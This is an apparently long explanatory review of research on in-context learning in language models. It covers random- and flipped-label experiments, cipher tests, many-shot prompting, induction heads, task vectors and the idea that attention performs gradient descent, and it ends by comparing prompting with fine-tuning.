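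It is less clear that the abstract condition measures task learning. If "1" stands for positive reviews, the model has to learn what "1" means, but it can still recognise from the text that the examples differ in sentiment. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model connects the new symbols with concepts from pretraining.

### A task that could not have been in the training data

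Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment and also measured the probability each model gave to the right label. Accuracy can hide a large change in this probability, since a model that gives the right label 95% with correctly labelled examples and 60% with randomly labelled ones is scored as correct both times.

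Kossen and colleagues tested models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, with every number of examples up to the most that would fit in the prompt. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made its probabilistic predictions significantly worse. For the largest LLaMA-2, with 70 billion weights, the average log-likelihood on film reviews fell by 0.51, so the typical probability of the right label dropped by about 40%. They think Min and colleagues missed this effect because they scored only the final answers, stopped at 16 examples in most tests and had just one model with more than 20 billion weights.

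One test used a task that was certainly new, based on private messages between two of the paper's authors. Each prompt contained messages labelled with their writer, and the model had to identify who wrote the next one. All but one of the models did better than guessing. The weights may have contained general information about how people's writing differs, but not which habits belonged to which of these two people, so the models must have learned that from the prompt.

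This is the best evidence in these label experiments that language models can learn a mapping from examples, but it shows less about how they learn it. A rule that counts which words each person uses would probably also beat guessing, and it needs no training on earlier tasks.

Kossen and colleagues found that flipped labels were harder to learn than arbitrary ones, which were harder than normal ones. The models learned to give flipped answers more often than not, but their predictions remained less certain than with normal labels, and the gap levelled off as examples were added. On film reviews, the smallest LLaMA-2's entropy, a measure of uncertainty with a maximum of 0.69 for two labels, was 0.52 higher with flipped labels than with correct ones. For the largest LLaMA-2, the difference was only 0.17 on film reviews but 0.40 on financial news.

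Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples cannot overcome the lasting effect of associations from pretraining, and they dispute Wei and colleagues' claim that large models override these associations. The two sets of results are compatible, however. Text-davinci-002 gave the flipped answer 77.5% of the time, far more than a model that ignored the examples would, but well short of its 90.3% accuracy with correct labels. The prompts Kossen and colleagues used had no room for more examples, so the levelling-off they saw doesn't show what thousands of examples would do.

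In Kossen and colleagues' last experiment, the labels switched from normal to flipped, or vice versa, halfway through the prompt. After equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, the models' predictions favoured the more recent kind. Kossen and colleagues count this as a departure from conventional learning, which should weigh all the data equally. Models might also learn this preference from text because it helps with prediction when the topic changes abruptly, as the coins do in Genewein and colleagues' sequences.

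### Label experiments on newer models

All these results concern models released between 2019 and 2023. Later experiments have mostly used small models with published weights, so they provide more evidence about the effect of size than about the strongest current systems.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on up to eight examples, and concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that are both correct and in agreement with the flipped label, and since a flipped label is always wrong, it could not have been anything else. The accuracies are more informative. These are for an instruction-tuned LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion weights:

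| Task | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 8 correct examples | Accuracy, 8 flipped examples | Answers that match the flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

On film reviews, eight flipped examples changed about half of the answers. A single one had lowered the model's score on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points, so its answers were still shifting at eight examples. On duplicate questions, the model was *more* accurate with flipped examples than with none, which makes sense if the examples mainly helped it identify the task. On news topics, where there are four labels, about a third of the answers matched neither the true label nor the flipped one. The experiment shows that eight flipped examples don't reliably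 reverse a small model's associations, though more might.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result for models at the bottom of this size range. All the models in that study, including a Mamba2 model with 1.3 billion weights and a Zamba2 model with 1.2 billion, learned flipped labels on tasks about text supplied in the prompt. Unlike standard transformers, these two models rely wholly or partly on a running summary of fixed size. Small size therefore doesn't always prevent a model from learning flipped labels, although the two studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differ.

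More examples do seem to help. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a test in which a language model adopted flipped labels for financial news, but needed far more examples than it did to adopt a persona. The shift was gradual, and a fitted equation predicted the probability of the flipped label from the number of examples and the size of a direct adjustment to the model's activations. On data not used to fit the equation, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour.

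A study of models that process images shows the difference between overriding an expectation and learning a new skill. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, edited pictures to contradict what models usually encounter in training, for example by giving a peacock three legs. When asked how many legs were visible, a model often answered "2". Sixteen examples with other pictures raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion weights) by 27.2 points on the edited pictures and by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less.

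The examples led the model to count the legs instead of recalling how many a peacock has. They included too few pictures to teach it to count legs, so the model was locating a task it already knew, even though this overrode a strong association. The examples helped little where the underlying visual skill was weak or absent.

### Changing the inputs instead of the labels

Abstract labels leave the text readable, so a model can still recognise the task from it. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced some of the words in the text. In one condition, a fixed cipher made the same substitutions throughout the prompt, so that "love" might always become "today". In the other, each occurrence of those words became a different random word. Both prompts are hard to read, but only the first contains a pattern that a model could learn, so the difference in accuracy between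 the two conditions measures learning from the prompt.

The differences were small but fairly consistent. With 20 examples, LLaMA 3.1 8B classified Amazon reviews with 72.3% accuracy under the fixed cipher and 64.7% under the random one. With 50 examples, the figures were 82.6% and 72.5%. Across four models and four datasets, the models did better with the fixed cipher in 13 of 16 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model did better overall than the 8-billion-parameter one, but the difference between ciphers was no larger.

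This is good evidence of learning, because no model can have met these ciphers in pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the models worked out what the words stood for. If "today" keeps appearing in positive reviews, a model could learn that it is a good sign by simply counting words and labels, and Fang and colleagues deliberately chose examples that shared scrambled words with the test review. Such counts would be less useful for picking the right ending to a passage. On that task, the fixed cipher raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 9.5 points but made almost no difference for two of the other three models.

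### Hundreds or thousands of examples

GPT-3 could process about 2,000 tokens at once, while some recent models can process a million. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues used the larger limit to study many-shot prompting systematically. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agarwal's group found strong gains from hundreds of examples on many tasks, including translation into languages with little training text, and that results on some tasks were comparable to fine-tuning. But accuracy did not always keep rising as the prompt grew, and a shorter prompt was sometimes better.

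Salim and colleagues extended the translation test to Javanese and Sundanese, using two models with 7 and 8 billion weights and prompts of up to a million tokens. Translations improved at first, but the gains levelled off at about 16,000 to 66,000 tokens of examples. Quality fell as the prompts approached the maximum length, in some cases to below what the models achieved without examples. For these models, adding text to the prompt soon stopped helping the way more data helps an ordinary learning algorithm.

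Unexpectedly, instructions and answers written only in the target language helped about as much as at least one of the two sets of sentence pairs. These texts contain no translations, so part of the benefit must have come from exposure to the language. In Reynolds and McDonell's French experiment, by contrast, the model had already learned French and mostly needed the prompt to indicate the task.

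More examples may help because the model works like nearest neighbours, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain an example close to the new question. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested this with up to 128 examples, choosing those most or least similar to each question. When the task was to sort customers' banking questions into categories, similar examples worked better, as the explanation predicts. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, where the examples included worked reasoning, similar examples did worse than dissimilar ones.

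Chung and colleagues infer that models learn procedures from such examples instead of matching patterns. But they measured similarity only between the questions, and similar-looking geometry problems can need different methods. A rule that selected examples with a similar solution might still work well. The result therefore counts against matching on the surface of the question, but not against every form of nearest-neighbour matching.

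They also found that accuracy on classification rose steadily with more examples, while accuracy on reasoning tasks was unstable in ordinary models and improved mainly in reasoning models. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while the reasoning it wrote before answering became 24% shorter. With this reasoning switched off, its accuracy with 128 examples was only 65.8%. These models seem to be able to use some of what they learn from a prompt only by writing out their reasoning before they answer.

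For classification, the choice of examples matters less as their number grows. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that with many examples, a random selection performs about as well as other selections, but they improved results further by adding a few examples similar to each question. Both findings fit a nearest-neighbour rule, because a large random set usually contains some close matches to the question and the added examples supply more.

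When the inputs are numbers, the words give no hint of the rule. Wei and colleagues report that large enough models can learn linear classification, in which the label depends on whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The model has to infer the weights from the examples. But points on the same side of a threshold tend to be near each other, so a model could also beat guessing by using the labels of the nearest examples. Only a clear improvement over this nearest-neighbour method would indicate that the model had learned a better rule.

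### Several tasks in one prompt

None of these experiments tests whether practice on some tasks makes a model faster at learning the next. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2023) tested this by putting five tasks in one prompt. The researchers included Matthew Botvinick and Jane Wang, who had worked on the earlier bandit networks. Here, though, the model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it could carry anything from one task to the next only in its activations.

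The researchers used text-davinci-002, the model that had followed most of the flipped labels. In the first experiment, the prompt described five machines that each turn an input *x* into an output *y*, and showed up to five input-output pairs for each machine. Each machine's outputs lay on its own straight line. The researchers had noticed that the model tends to predict positive, rising functions, so they chose falling lines, with slopes around −2 and intercepts close to −100.

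The model's error fell within each task and from one task to the next. On average, an additional task reduced the squared error a little under half as much as an additional example within a task. To find out why, Coda-Forno and colleagues asked the model for predictions before giving it any data from the next task. At first it predicted rising, positive lines. After two tasks it predicted falling, negative ones, and after three its expected intercept had moved close to −100.

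The second experiment was a two-armed bandit set in five casinos, with ten choices in each. The model's regret fell across the casinos. In the first casino, it did worse than two standard algorithms. After four casinos, it matched the simpler algorithm, which always picks the machine with the best estimated payout, and was only slightly behind the other, a version of UCB.

The model's estimate of the average reward also changed here, falling from 545 points before the first casino to 6.5 by the end. The machines' true average was zero, so the final estimate was far more realistic but still too high. A simple average of the rewards in the prompt would also tend to be too high, because the prompt includes rewards only from the machines the model chose, and it chose the better ones more often.

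### Whether pooling would be enough

Suppose a program just pools statistics from the earlier tasks by fitting a line to each of the first four machines, averaging the slopes and intercepts, and using the average line as its first guess for the fifth. With lines drawn as in the experiment, its first guess has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 65, compared with about 216 for a program that always starts by guessing zero.

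It can also make learning faster after the first guess. One of the prompts in the paper gives *y* = −209 at *x* = 52 for the fifth machine. The pooling program has found that the intercepts hardly vary from −100, so it can work out the slope from this single pair:

```
slope          = (−209 + 100) / 52   ≈ −2.1
forecast at 18 = −100 + 18 × (−2.1)  ≈ −138
```

The next pair in the prompt is *x* = 18, *y* = −138. For comparison, Coda-Forno and colleagues used a Bayesian regression that starts each task with a prior favoring a slope and intercept near zero. It would predict a *y* of about −72.

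A predictor that pools statistics would therefore show the same kind of gain as text-davinci-002. The model could still have learned across tasks, since pooling counts as learning to learn whenever it makes learning on the next task faster, and it is how the program in the coin example improved from coin to coin. But the gain isn't evidence of anything more elaborate than pooling. The published comparison includes a regression that is given the true distribution of lines, but not one that must estimate this distribution from the earlier tasks.

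Coda-Forno and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the language model's choices in the bandit task. Over the five casinos, the language model came to rely more on the difference between the machines' estimated payouts and became slightly more willing to try the less familiar machine. The first change could follow from its new expectations about rewards alone, so it may not show anything beyond pooling. A ten-point difference matters little to a player who expects rewards in the hundreds or thousands, but a lot to one who expects about six.

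The last experiment used 42 real datasets, with every variable rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each prompt contained five tasks chosen at random, with five data points each. Practice on earlier tasks again reduced the error, after which the model matched Bayesian regression and did slightly worse than a random forest. However, most of the improvement was in the first guess, which is useful but is not faster learning. The model gave fewer answers at or beyond the ends of the range, which it could do just from the size of the earlier outputs.

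The error was also lower when the current data point resembled points from earlier tasks. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that the model transfers what it has learned between similar tasks. But the model could also produce this pattern by averaging the outputs of similar points, regardless of which task they came from.

They repeated the test on real data with the newly released GPT-4. The model also improved over the tasks, but was slightly less accurate than the older model both before and after practice. A related experiment in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) was less successful. Each prompt contained three rounds of practice before the test question. In each round, the model received a random walk of 500 steps around a five-by-five grid, with a word for each square, and three solved examples of a rule. Although the grid, the words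 and the rule were the same every time, the model still performed poorly on the test question.

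## What researchers find inside the models

Researchers often can't tell from label experiments whether a model copies the labels of similar examples or works out what the labels mean, so they also study the computation behind its predictions. In a small network, they can sometimes identify the method from the weights. In a larger one, they can train a simple predictor, called a probe, to recover some quantity from the activations, or alter a component and measure how the output changes. Once they know the mechanism, they can also predict how the network will respond to untested prompts.

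### How an induction head copies a pattern

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the context, and each layer adds to that list. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query for the current position and a key and a value for every position so far. The head then adds a weighted average of the values to the current position's list, giving the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query.

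Suppose a passage begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "sat" also holds a record of "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches this record, so it attends mostly to "sat" and makes "sat" more probable as the next token. Researchers call the later head an induction head.

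*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens twice and checking which attention heads copy the token that came next the first time. Training can't teach a model which random token will follow another, so that information has to come from the prompt. The weights contain only the general rule of predicting whatever came next last time.

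The rule is very close to nearest neighbours. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, write it for sequences of numerical vectors:

```
prediction = Σ_i w_i × (what followed item i)
w_i        = exp(β × s_i) / Σ_j exp(β × s_j)
```

Here *s_i* is the similarity between the current item and the earlier item *i*. This is a case of the kernel regression formula from the comparison with standard estimators. If two earlier items have similarities of 1 and 0.5, a β of 2 gives them weights of 73% and 27%. A β of 20 gives the first item more than 99.99% of the weight, so the head effectively copies what followed the best match.

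### How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or similar circuits that match by meaning, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning on ordinary text as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. This measure includes any benefit from a longer context, and few-shot tasks are only a small part of that.

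"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compares the loss of 34 transformers at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, at many points in training. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. Before this rise, context beyond about 50 tokens did little to reduce the loss. Induction heads appeared during the same period of training as the rise.

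The new rule also caused errors. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads and better in-context learning may appear together because the models learn at that point to combine heads from different layers, which would help other mechanisms too. To get stronger evidence of a direct link, they changed the architecture so that each token's key could include the key of the token before it. This change allows a one-layer model to form an induction head. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, which they barely did without it, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

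The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational.

The larger models contained induction heads that behaved more abstractly. One, in a model with 13 billion parameters, helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose meaning should come next. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with a fruit or an animal. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. This fits the account by Han and colleagues, in which a model classifies a new item by averaging the labels of similar examples.

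Induction heads give a clear but modest example of learning to learn. Training produces a rule that extracts more from each passage than the untrained network could, and the rule works on sequences unlike any in the training text. But it is no more sophisticated than the standard estimators.

### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether forms of in-context learning other than copying depend on induction heads. They trained two language models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. For one model, they ignored the loss on every token that a model could predict by finding an earlier copy of the same two-token sequence. This removed 31.7% of the training signal and most of the reward for copying.

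After 5,000 steps, the standard model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control model that lost the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the drop.

The researchers then gave both models five examples of each of 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce from its own knowledge or skills, such as naming a country's capital. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. A second version of the test excluded such examples. The table gives average accuracy:

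| Tasks | Standard model | Altered model | Standard model, answer excluded | Altered model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (11 tasks) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation of words (8 tasks) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level tasks (3 tasks) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Across all the tasks, the altered model did about as well as the standard one. The standard model did better on the sentence-level tasks, but its lead disappeared when the examples left out the correct answer, so the model couldn't copy it. That version of the tasks probably favours the altered model, though, because repeating an answer from the examples is always wrong, and the altered model's training discouraged repetition.

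Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, using only tokens that copying could not predict. The standard model no longer showed a sudden improvement. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems mainly to reflect copying, and is weak evidence of when models acquire other abilities.

This is good evidence against a single mechanism for all in-context learning, although the altered model still had some weak induction heads and both models were fairly inaccurate. But it isn't evidence that models can learn new input-output relations without copying, because most of these tasks test whether a model can retrieve something it learned in training. For example, a model can't work out from five other pairs of countries and capitals that the capital of Egypt is Cairo.

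Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models also have attention heads that copy whole words or concepts, working in parallel with those that copy individual tokens. The concept heads were responsible for tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers disabled the token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

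### Activations that carry a task

If examples help a model locate a known task, the model should contain some record of which task it has located. Two groups reported such records in 2023. Hendel and colleagues called them task vectors, and Todd and colleagues called them function vectors. A function vector is a compact activation that researchers can take from one prompt and insert into another. For example, they might take it from a prompt with pairs of opposites and insert it while the model processes the single word "hot". If the model then answers "cold", the vector must have supplied the task, because the second prompt has no examples.

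According to Şahin and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that the heads that produce function vectors matter more for few-shot tasks than induction heads do. The function-vector heads also developed in the model trained without a reward for copying, and they remained important there for the tasks in the table.

Function vectors fit task location well, since a short list of numbers could select the right skill but could hardly contain the vocabulary needed for translation. However, a vector that researchers can move could also hold a newly learned rule. If a model estimated a new slope from the examples in its prompt, it could hold that slope in a compact activation, and moving the activation would transfer the rule. Researchers have to find out what the vector contains to tell whether it selects a stored task or holds a new rule.

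### Two circuits for the same sequences

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer, small enough for them to trace its computations, on sequences generated by Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities for moving between them. The researchers drew a fixed set of chains before training, and each training sequence came from one of them.

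On a long sequence from a familiar chain, two methods give almost the same forecasts. The network can count what followed earlier visits to the current state, or it can identify the chain and use the probabilities stored in its weights. Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each method. In both, the first layer combines each state with the one before it. The second layers differ:

```
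Counting:     forecast = average of the states that followed
                         earlier visits to the current state

Recognition:  φ        = average of λ(previous state, state)
                         over the whole context
              forecast = ψ(current state, φ)
```

The counting circuit is an induction head that averages over all its matches instead of choosing one. In effect, it keeps a histogram for each state, and it works on chains that were not on the list. In the recognition circuit, λ is a learned summary of each pair of states, and the average of these summaries, φ, is the task vector. A later part of the network, the function ψ, uses φ and the current state to retrieve the forecast.

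When the researchers took φ from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another, the network made the predictions appropriate to the first chain. Using probes, they found that φ mostly represented the probability of each known chain rather than the counts of pairs of states. These probabilities are the posterior weights in the formula for the best predictor, so this circuit locates a task among those it already knows.

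Gibson and colleagues could therefore tell from the circuits which method the network was using, even when they couldn't tell from its forecasts on familiar sequences. They also show that, in some architectures, the recognition design can forecast new chains well. So finding a task vector in a network doesn't prove that the network is limited to the tasks it has stored.

Which circuit developed depended on the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94, the network learned to recognise chains. With more, it suddenly developed the counting circuit, and could later switch to recognition with extra training. Gibson and colleagues estimated from the time this switch took that it would never happen with more than about 7,000 chains, perhaps because the network can't store that many. Wurgaft and colleagues had modelled similar networks as a mixture of a memorising and a generalising predictor.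 The circuits provide a mechanism for that mixture, at least in this small network.

The lower threshold depended on how quickly the two circuits developed relative to each other. It roughly doubled when the researchers slowed learning in the counting circuit, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain. Neither change affected the variety of the training chains, so a threshold like the one Raventós and colleagues found for linear functions may also depend on how quickly each solution develops.

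### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that an attention layer can improve a small model of the data. This could explain how a network extends a trend beyond its examples, which copying and counting can't. Bai and colleagues' larger constructions build on the same idea.

Suppose we want coefficients *W* that predict *y* from *x*. With *N* examples, the loss and the change that one step of gradient descent makes to *W* are

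```
L(W)        = (1/2N) × Σ_i (W·x_i − y_i)²
change in W = −(η/N) × Σ_i (W·x_i − y_i) × x_i
```

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If *W* starts at zero, it becomes (η/*N*) × Σ_i *y_i* *x_i* after one step. The prediction for a new input *x* is then

```
prediction = (η/N) × Σ_i y_i × (x_i · x)
```

An attention head can compute the same sum. The query is the new input *x*, each key is an example input *x_i*, and each value is the output *y_i*, scaled by η/*N*. This requires linear attention, in which the head uses the raw match between query and key. Most transformers instead apply softmax, which turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one, as in the formula for the induction head.

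Suppose the example pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and the learning rate is 0.3. One step of gradient descent changes the slope from 0 to 0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5, so it predicts 4.5. The attention head multiplies 3 by each example input, which gives 3 and 6. It then computes 0.15 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4), which is also 4.5.

The right answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. But the layer also subtracts the new slope's prediction from each example's output, which leaves the pairs (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). A second layer can apply the same procedure to these remainders and raise the prediction to about 5.6. The fitted slope exists only implicitly in the activations.

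von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems with ten input variables and ten examples. Its predictions closely matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the construction. Averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a network with the same loss. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse together.

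This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers compared the weights as well as the outputs. However, the method they found in the model is weak, because one step of gradient descent from zero is, apart from the learning rate, the averaging method that did badly in Garg and colleagues' tests. The outer loop has mainly set a learning rate that suits the family of problems, much as it might set a pseudo-count for a histogram. A single step is also a form of kernel smoothing, as the researchers note, so at this scale gradient descent and a weighted average of examples are the same calculation.

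Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, but a variant of gradient descent called GD++ matched them well. GD++ also transforms the inputs at each step to even out differences in scale between directions in the data, so each step reduces the error more. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to tune a learning rate and a transformation strength for each layer, ten numbers in all.

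In separate work from 2022, Akyürek and colleagues gave a more complicated construction of a transformer that performs one step of gradient descent. They also trained transformers on linear regression and used probes to show that the later layers encode the coefficients of a fitted model. This suggests that the networks compute something like a regression, but those coefficients could come from either gradient descent or an exact solution.

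### Learning a model of a sequence

The 2023 work by von Oswald and colleagues moved closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, without arranging the data into solved examples. In the simplest task, each item was a list of numbers, and a hidden matrix turned each item into the next. The matrix was different for each sequence, so to predict well, a model has to estimate it from the items so far.

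Probes showed that the first layer combined each item with the one before it, as the first step of an induction head does. Each combined pair can serve as a training example, with the earlier item as the input and the later one as the output. According to the paper, later layers then fit a linear model to these pairs.

The researchers compared seven steps of a proposed fitting algorithm, which resembles GD++, with a transformer that has seven attention layers. As the context grew, the errors of both fell in almost the same way. The match is more convincing because the researchers had chosen the algorithm's settings to make it accurate, not to imitate the network. Probes also recovered the next item more accurately from deeper layers, but any network that gradually refines its prediction would show this. The probes recovered an intermediate quantity that the algorithm computes, which is more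 specific evidence, though a probe can't show whether the network uses it.

These results are evidence against the models using nearest neighbours on this task. Averaging over similar items works much less well as the items get longer, because close matches become rare. Least-squares linear regression is barely affected.

The networks could also do ordinary linear regression from examples in the prompt, although they had trained only on sequences. Their first layer pairs every two neighbouring items, so it correctly pairs each input with its output but mistakenly pairs each output with the unrelated input that follows. The mistaken pairs make predictions worse at first, before further examples improve them. Researchers have observed a similar early rise in error in large language models.

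Theoretical work shows that what a transformer learns to do in context depends on its training data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads a one-layer linear transformer to perform one step of gradient descent if the first item of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution. Recovering the true process behind the sequence requires a stronger condition, so a network can learn to run a learning algorithm and still get the wrong answer.

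### Objections, and the gap to language models

The early experiments put each input and its output into a single token, unlike ordinary text. In the same paper, von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on inputs and outputs in separate tokens. The first layer learned to combine them, and the second then performed a gradient step. Training took about ten times as long, and the first layer needed softmax.

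A critic on a forum for AI alignment research thought linear attention was a bigger problem. One gradient step on a linear model is a linear operation, so it is less remarkable than it sounds that a linear layer can imitate it. The match also worsened as the networks became more realistic. In the 2022 experiments, a single softmax head could not match one gradient step, and two heads came closer but did not match it exactly. The critic also distrusted GD++ because the researchers had introduced this new method, which has adjustable numbers, after plain gradient descent failed to fit.

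The 2023 experiments partly address these points, because they used standard transformers with softmax. When von Oswald and colleagues replaced any one layer after the first with linear attention, performance barely changed, provided the items were long enough. Training had apparently led these layers to behave almost linearly. But for the full networks, the researchers relied on error curves and probes and did not match the weights as they had for a single layer, so another algorithm with similar intermediate results could still explain the findings.

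The tasks are also a limitation, because the networks were trained only on regression problems or simple sequences, and a regression prompt contains all the information needed to answer it. If a prompt gives the capitals of France and Spain and then asks for Germany's, a language model has to recognise the task and recall a fact that the prompt doesn't contain. It is unclear what a gradient step would fit in that case. According to the 2022 paper, its findings probably explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

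In 2023, Dai and colleagues claimed that GPT models learn from examples in the prompt by implicit gradient descent. They rewrote the equation for attention so that the examples appear to add a gradient update to the weights, and compared this implied update with real fine-tuning. A critic objected that the rewriting works for any linear attention layer, whatever the layer does. Some of the reported similarities also followed from how the researchers set up the fine-tuning. The similarity they measured between attention patterns was at most 0.69, where 1 means identical. Two updates that both improve performance may well resemble each other more than random updates do, even if they come from different methods. Shen and colleagues argued in 2023 that the evidence from small networks does not carry over to pretrained language models.

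An experiment like the one on task vectors could test whether a language model learns in context by gradient descent. Claude 3 Opus predicted new linear functions almost as accurately as linear regression, but researchers can't tell from its errors how it did so. If they could find an activation that holds the estimated slope, they could change it from 2 to 3 and check whether the prediction for an input of 10 rises by 10. They could then follow the estimate from layer to layer. An estimate that improved gradually as the model repeatedly corrected its error would support gradient descent, while a slope computed in one step, or a prediction assembled from the nearest examples, would count against it.

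## How learning in context differs from changing the weights

A language model that ran gradient descent in its activations would still differ from a fine-tuned model, because what it learned would be lost when the context ended. Suppose we want to teach a model a hundred invented facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". That sentence comes from *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025). We could put the facts in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. With either method, the model might then complete "femp are more dangerous than" correctly. The methods would still differ in how long the facts last, how many the model can hold, how much computation they need, and what else the model can infer from them.

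### Duration, storage and cost

A fact in the prompt lasts until someone clears the context. *Nested Learning* compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. A model has only what it learned in training and what is in its current context.

A fine-tuned model keeps the fact in later conversations, although further training can overwrite it. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, point out that fine-tuning all the weights adds no storage, so the new facts share a fixed number of bits with everything learned in pretraining. *CL-bench* (2026) cites the risk that fine-tuning causes forgetting, along with the computation it requires, as a reason to supply new knowledge in the context instead. A fact in the context is easier to remove, but the model has to recompute everything after the deleted sentence,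 because the activations at later positions already contain information from it.

A context can hold only a limited number of facts, and a model may not make full use of them. Chlon and Huang put a table of four invented facts in the context of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights. Each fact paired a fixed key with one of eight words, so specifying one of the 4,096 possible tables takes 12 bits. GPT-2's answers carried only 5.14 bits of information about the table, or 43%.

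The weights can hold far more. Chlon and Huang cite estimates that language models store a few bits of knowledge per weight. At two bits per weight, GPT-2 would have room for about 20 million such tables if it stored nothing else.

Getting text into the weights takes repetition, however. In another test, GPT-2 had to continue a passage of text from a cue of eight tokens. It either had the passage in its context or had trained on it for 1, 4 or 16 passes. The figures are the average loss in bits per token, with ranges over four passages:

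| Method | Passage of 512 tokens | Passage of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the context | 0.62–1.92 | 5.16–5.52 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 pass | 5.44–6.64 | 4.70–5.32 |
| Fine-tuning, 4 passes | 2.91–4.46 | 2.44–2.96 |
| Fine-tuning, 16 passes | 0.23–0.36 | 0.30–0.39 |

On the short passage, the model with the text in its context typically gave the right token a probability between 26% and 65%. After one pass of fine-tuning, that probability was 1 or 2%, but after 16 passes it was about 80%. On the long passage, the context helped little because only the last 960 tokens fitted into it.

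Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation at first because the model has to train on the same facts repeatedly. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, because the program also has to work out how to change each weight. If our hundred facts take up 1,000 tokens, 16 passes take about as much computation as reading 48,000 tokens. A model that reread the facts before every question would reach that total after 48 questions. Developers can avoid rereading by saving the activations, but these take up memory, and the model still has to attend to them at every new token. Prompting therefore takes less computation for a few questions, while fine-tuning takes less for facts that a model will use many thousands of times.

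### What a model can infer from new facts

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether models can draw conclusions from new facts. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning. Most of the questions required the model to reverse a statement or combine two.

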